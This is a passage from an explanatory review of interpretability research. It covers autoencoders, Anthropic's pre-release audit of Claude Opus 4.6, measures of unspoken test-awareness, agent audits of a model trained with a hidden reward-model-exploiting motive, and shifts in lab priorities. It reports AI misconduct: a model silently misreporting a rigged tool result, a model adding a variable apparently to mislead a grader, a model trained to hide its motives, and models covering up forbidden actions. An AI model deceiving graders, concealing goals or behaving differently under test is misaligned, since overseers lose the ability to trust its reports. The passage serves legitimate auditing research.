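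In all these comparisons, the researcher already knew the concept and could produce examples of it. Peng, Movva and others argued in 2025 that this explains the bad results, and that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Nanda and colleagues largely agree. They credit autoencoders with revealing a hidden goal, plans that a model had not written down, and the fact that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. They recommend building a dataset instead of using autoencoders once researchers know what they want to study.

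Simpler methods now compete with autoencoders in discovery too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without training a dictionary. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. In a further study, they examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

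Discovery is hard to benchmark because a list of successes leaves out the searches that found nothing. Audits of real models are more informative if someone checks the findings with other methods.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several findings and how they checked each one.

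Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", as though the model were treating the input as coming from a Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned others. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and the researchers later found such examples.

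The training data is good corroboration because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder was necessary. Someone who saw only the Russian answers might also have suspected the training data, and nobody ran the investigation without the autoencoder for comparison.

In another test, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces influence through autoencoder features supported this, showing that both numbers influenced the final answer but 491 had more influence. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

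A third finding concerned a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was told not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

The researchers then studied awareness of grading in Opus 4.6 with a toy prompt that asked for an odd number but rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. They edited the description of one activation so that even numbers brought a penalty, then turned the edit into a steering vector. Steering with this vector produced more odd answers than steering with a random one. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it probably changed something upstream of the choice. But the behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

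### How often does the model suspect a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured unspoken suspicion of being tested across 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as aware if a grader model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. On 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

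In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, it never voiced any suspicion. It counted as aware in 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

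Counting any one of 50 tokens makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If the method wrongly reported suspicion at one token in a thousand, and the tokens were independent, it would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. By the same formula, a rate of 26% requires a reference to testing at only 0.6% of tokens.

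The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it voiced suspicion more often than suspicion appeared in the descriptions, partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens of a long answer. The rates are therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise. The study didn't compare the measure with probes or with asking the model afterwards, which might also work.

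### A model with a planted motive

Interpretability tools can be compared with simpler methods more fairly on a deliberately misaligned model, because the right answer is known. Marks and others trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models used to train chatbots. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to responses that recommended seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why it did so.

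Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models; finding the odd habits was not enough. The agents could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

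Anthropic reports that agents without the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. A winning agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the answer, and found one that identified this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

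This is a clear win over the baselines tested, but three details weaken it:

- The verbaliser, which began as a copy of the misaligned model, had already absorbed the fictional study, an advantage that the sparse autoencoder lacked. A fair auditor would have the weights too, but a copy trained to answer questions about itself from text alone would be a useful extra baseline.
- The researchers had to choose a suitable layer. Autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.
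- They extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that it undervalued such reports. This seems reasonable, but it favours the agents that have such evidence.

Simple search also worked very well when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study. They often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder's advantage matters most when the cause is missing from the data or nobody can search the data.

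### Do explanations help people?

Most controlled studies with people test explanations of inputs, and their results are mixed. In 2020 Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation, including LIME, helped people predict a classifier's output. LIME helped with tabular data but not reliably with text, and one other method helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. In a 2021 study by Bansal and others, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

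Repairing models with these tools has gone better in at least one case. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people without machine-learning experience to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The participants deleted words that LIME had highlighted but that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the retrained classifier did better on a separate set of web pages. However, this classifier's fault was unusually visible.

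There is less evidence on explanations of internals. In 2025, four teams of researchers investigated the model with the planted motive without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the motive, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from this exercise how much interpretability contributed by itself. A better study would give interpretability tools to half the teams and keep everything else the same.

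### How reliable are AI agents as investigators?

Agents can run many more experiments than people can, and Tigges and colleagues have already used them to describe neurons. But agents are still unreliable auditors. In an earlier version of the same game, from July 2025, an agent built by Bricken and others succeeded in about 13% of investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

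Repetition helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. At a success rate of 13%, and if runs were independent, 17 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.87^{17} \approx 0.91$$

But about 15 of the 17 reports would be wrong or incomplete, and in a real audit there is no answer key.

The runs aren't independent either, because agents tend to make the same mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did worse with all the training data than with the pretraining data alone. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they searched there and missed the fictional study. More runs of the same agent would repeat that mistake. Newer models may do better than Sonnet 4.6, but researchers would have to check that those models haven't already learned about the game from published papers. Fraser-Taliente and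 colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 to avoid this problem.

### Two laboratories change direction

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable task on current models as a proxy. It first tries prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complex methods only if these fail. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm any insights.

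They favour the pragmatic approach partly because progress has been disappointing. Autoencoders still leave a significant error, models compensate for ablated parts, and current systems act over many steps with tools, which makes the computation much harder to trace. They also point out that newer models show behaviour worth explaining, such as recognising when they are being tested. They think an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach, but they don't say that ambitious work should stop.

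Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) says the team has moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical priorities are monitoring activations for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

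People want to monitor models' internals because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people want to trace what caused this behavior. Natural language autoencoders are better suited to tracing causes than to monitoring. They generate hundreds of words per activation, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring, so probes may be more practical for that.

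Both announcements partly reflect judgements about urgency. A laboratory that expects very capable AI soon has reason to prefer research that produces useful results quickly, even if full understanding is achievable.

### The case for full understanding

Critics of the pragmatic turn object to how it measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability takes extra work but has to compete with methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not it explains anything. It counts natural language autoencoders as failures because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. That verdict is too harsh given the audit results. The concern about which research survives is more serious, because a probe that detects harmful prompts perfectly may teach us nothing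 about why the model answers them.

Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that performance on a task can measure understanding. For instance, if refusal depends on a single direction, then removing that direction should stop the model from refusing. A full account of a model should let researchers make many predictions like this that they couldn't make from a probe.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Neither commenter says much about neural networks, where the question is whether full understanding is feasible.

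Much of the original case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, and versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly interpretable. On this view, the failures of sparse autoencoders are evidence against one way of decomposing networks, and researchers should study the neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work.

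If Cammarata is right about language models too, researchers could work without dictionaries and avoid their reconstruction errors, which were one of DeepMind's reasons for giving up. Even with legible neurons, models would still compensate for ablated parts, and a long series of tool calls would still be hard to follow. There would also be far too many neurons for people to read, so AI agents would have to do most of the reading. In Anthropic's test, agents without access to the training data missed the planted motive at least 85% of the time, even with a natural language autoencoder.
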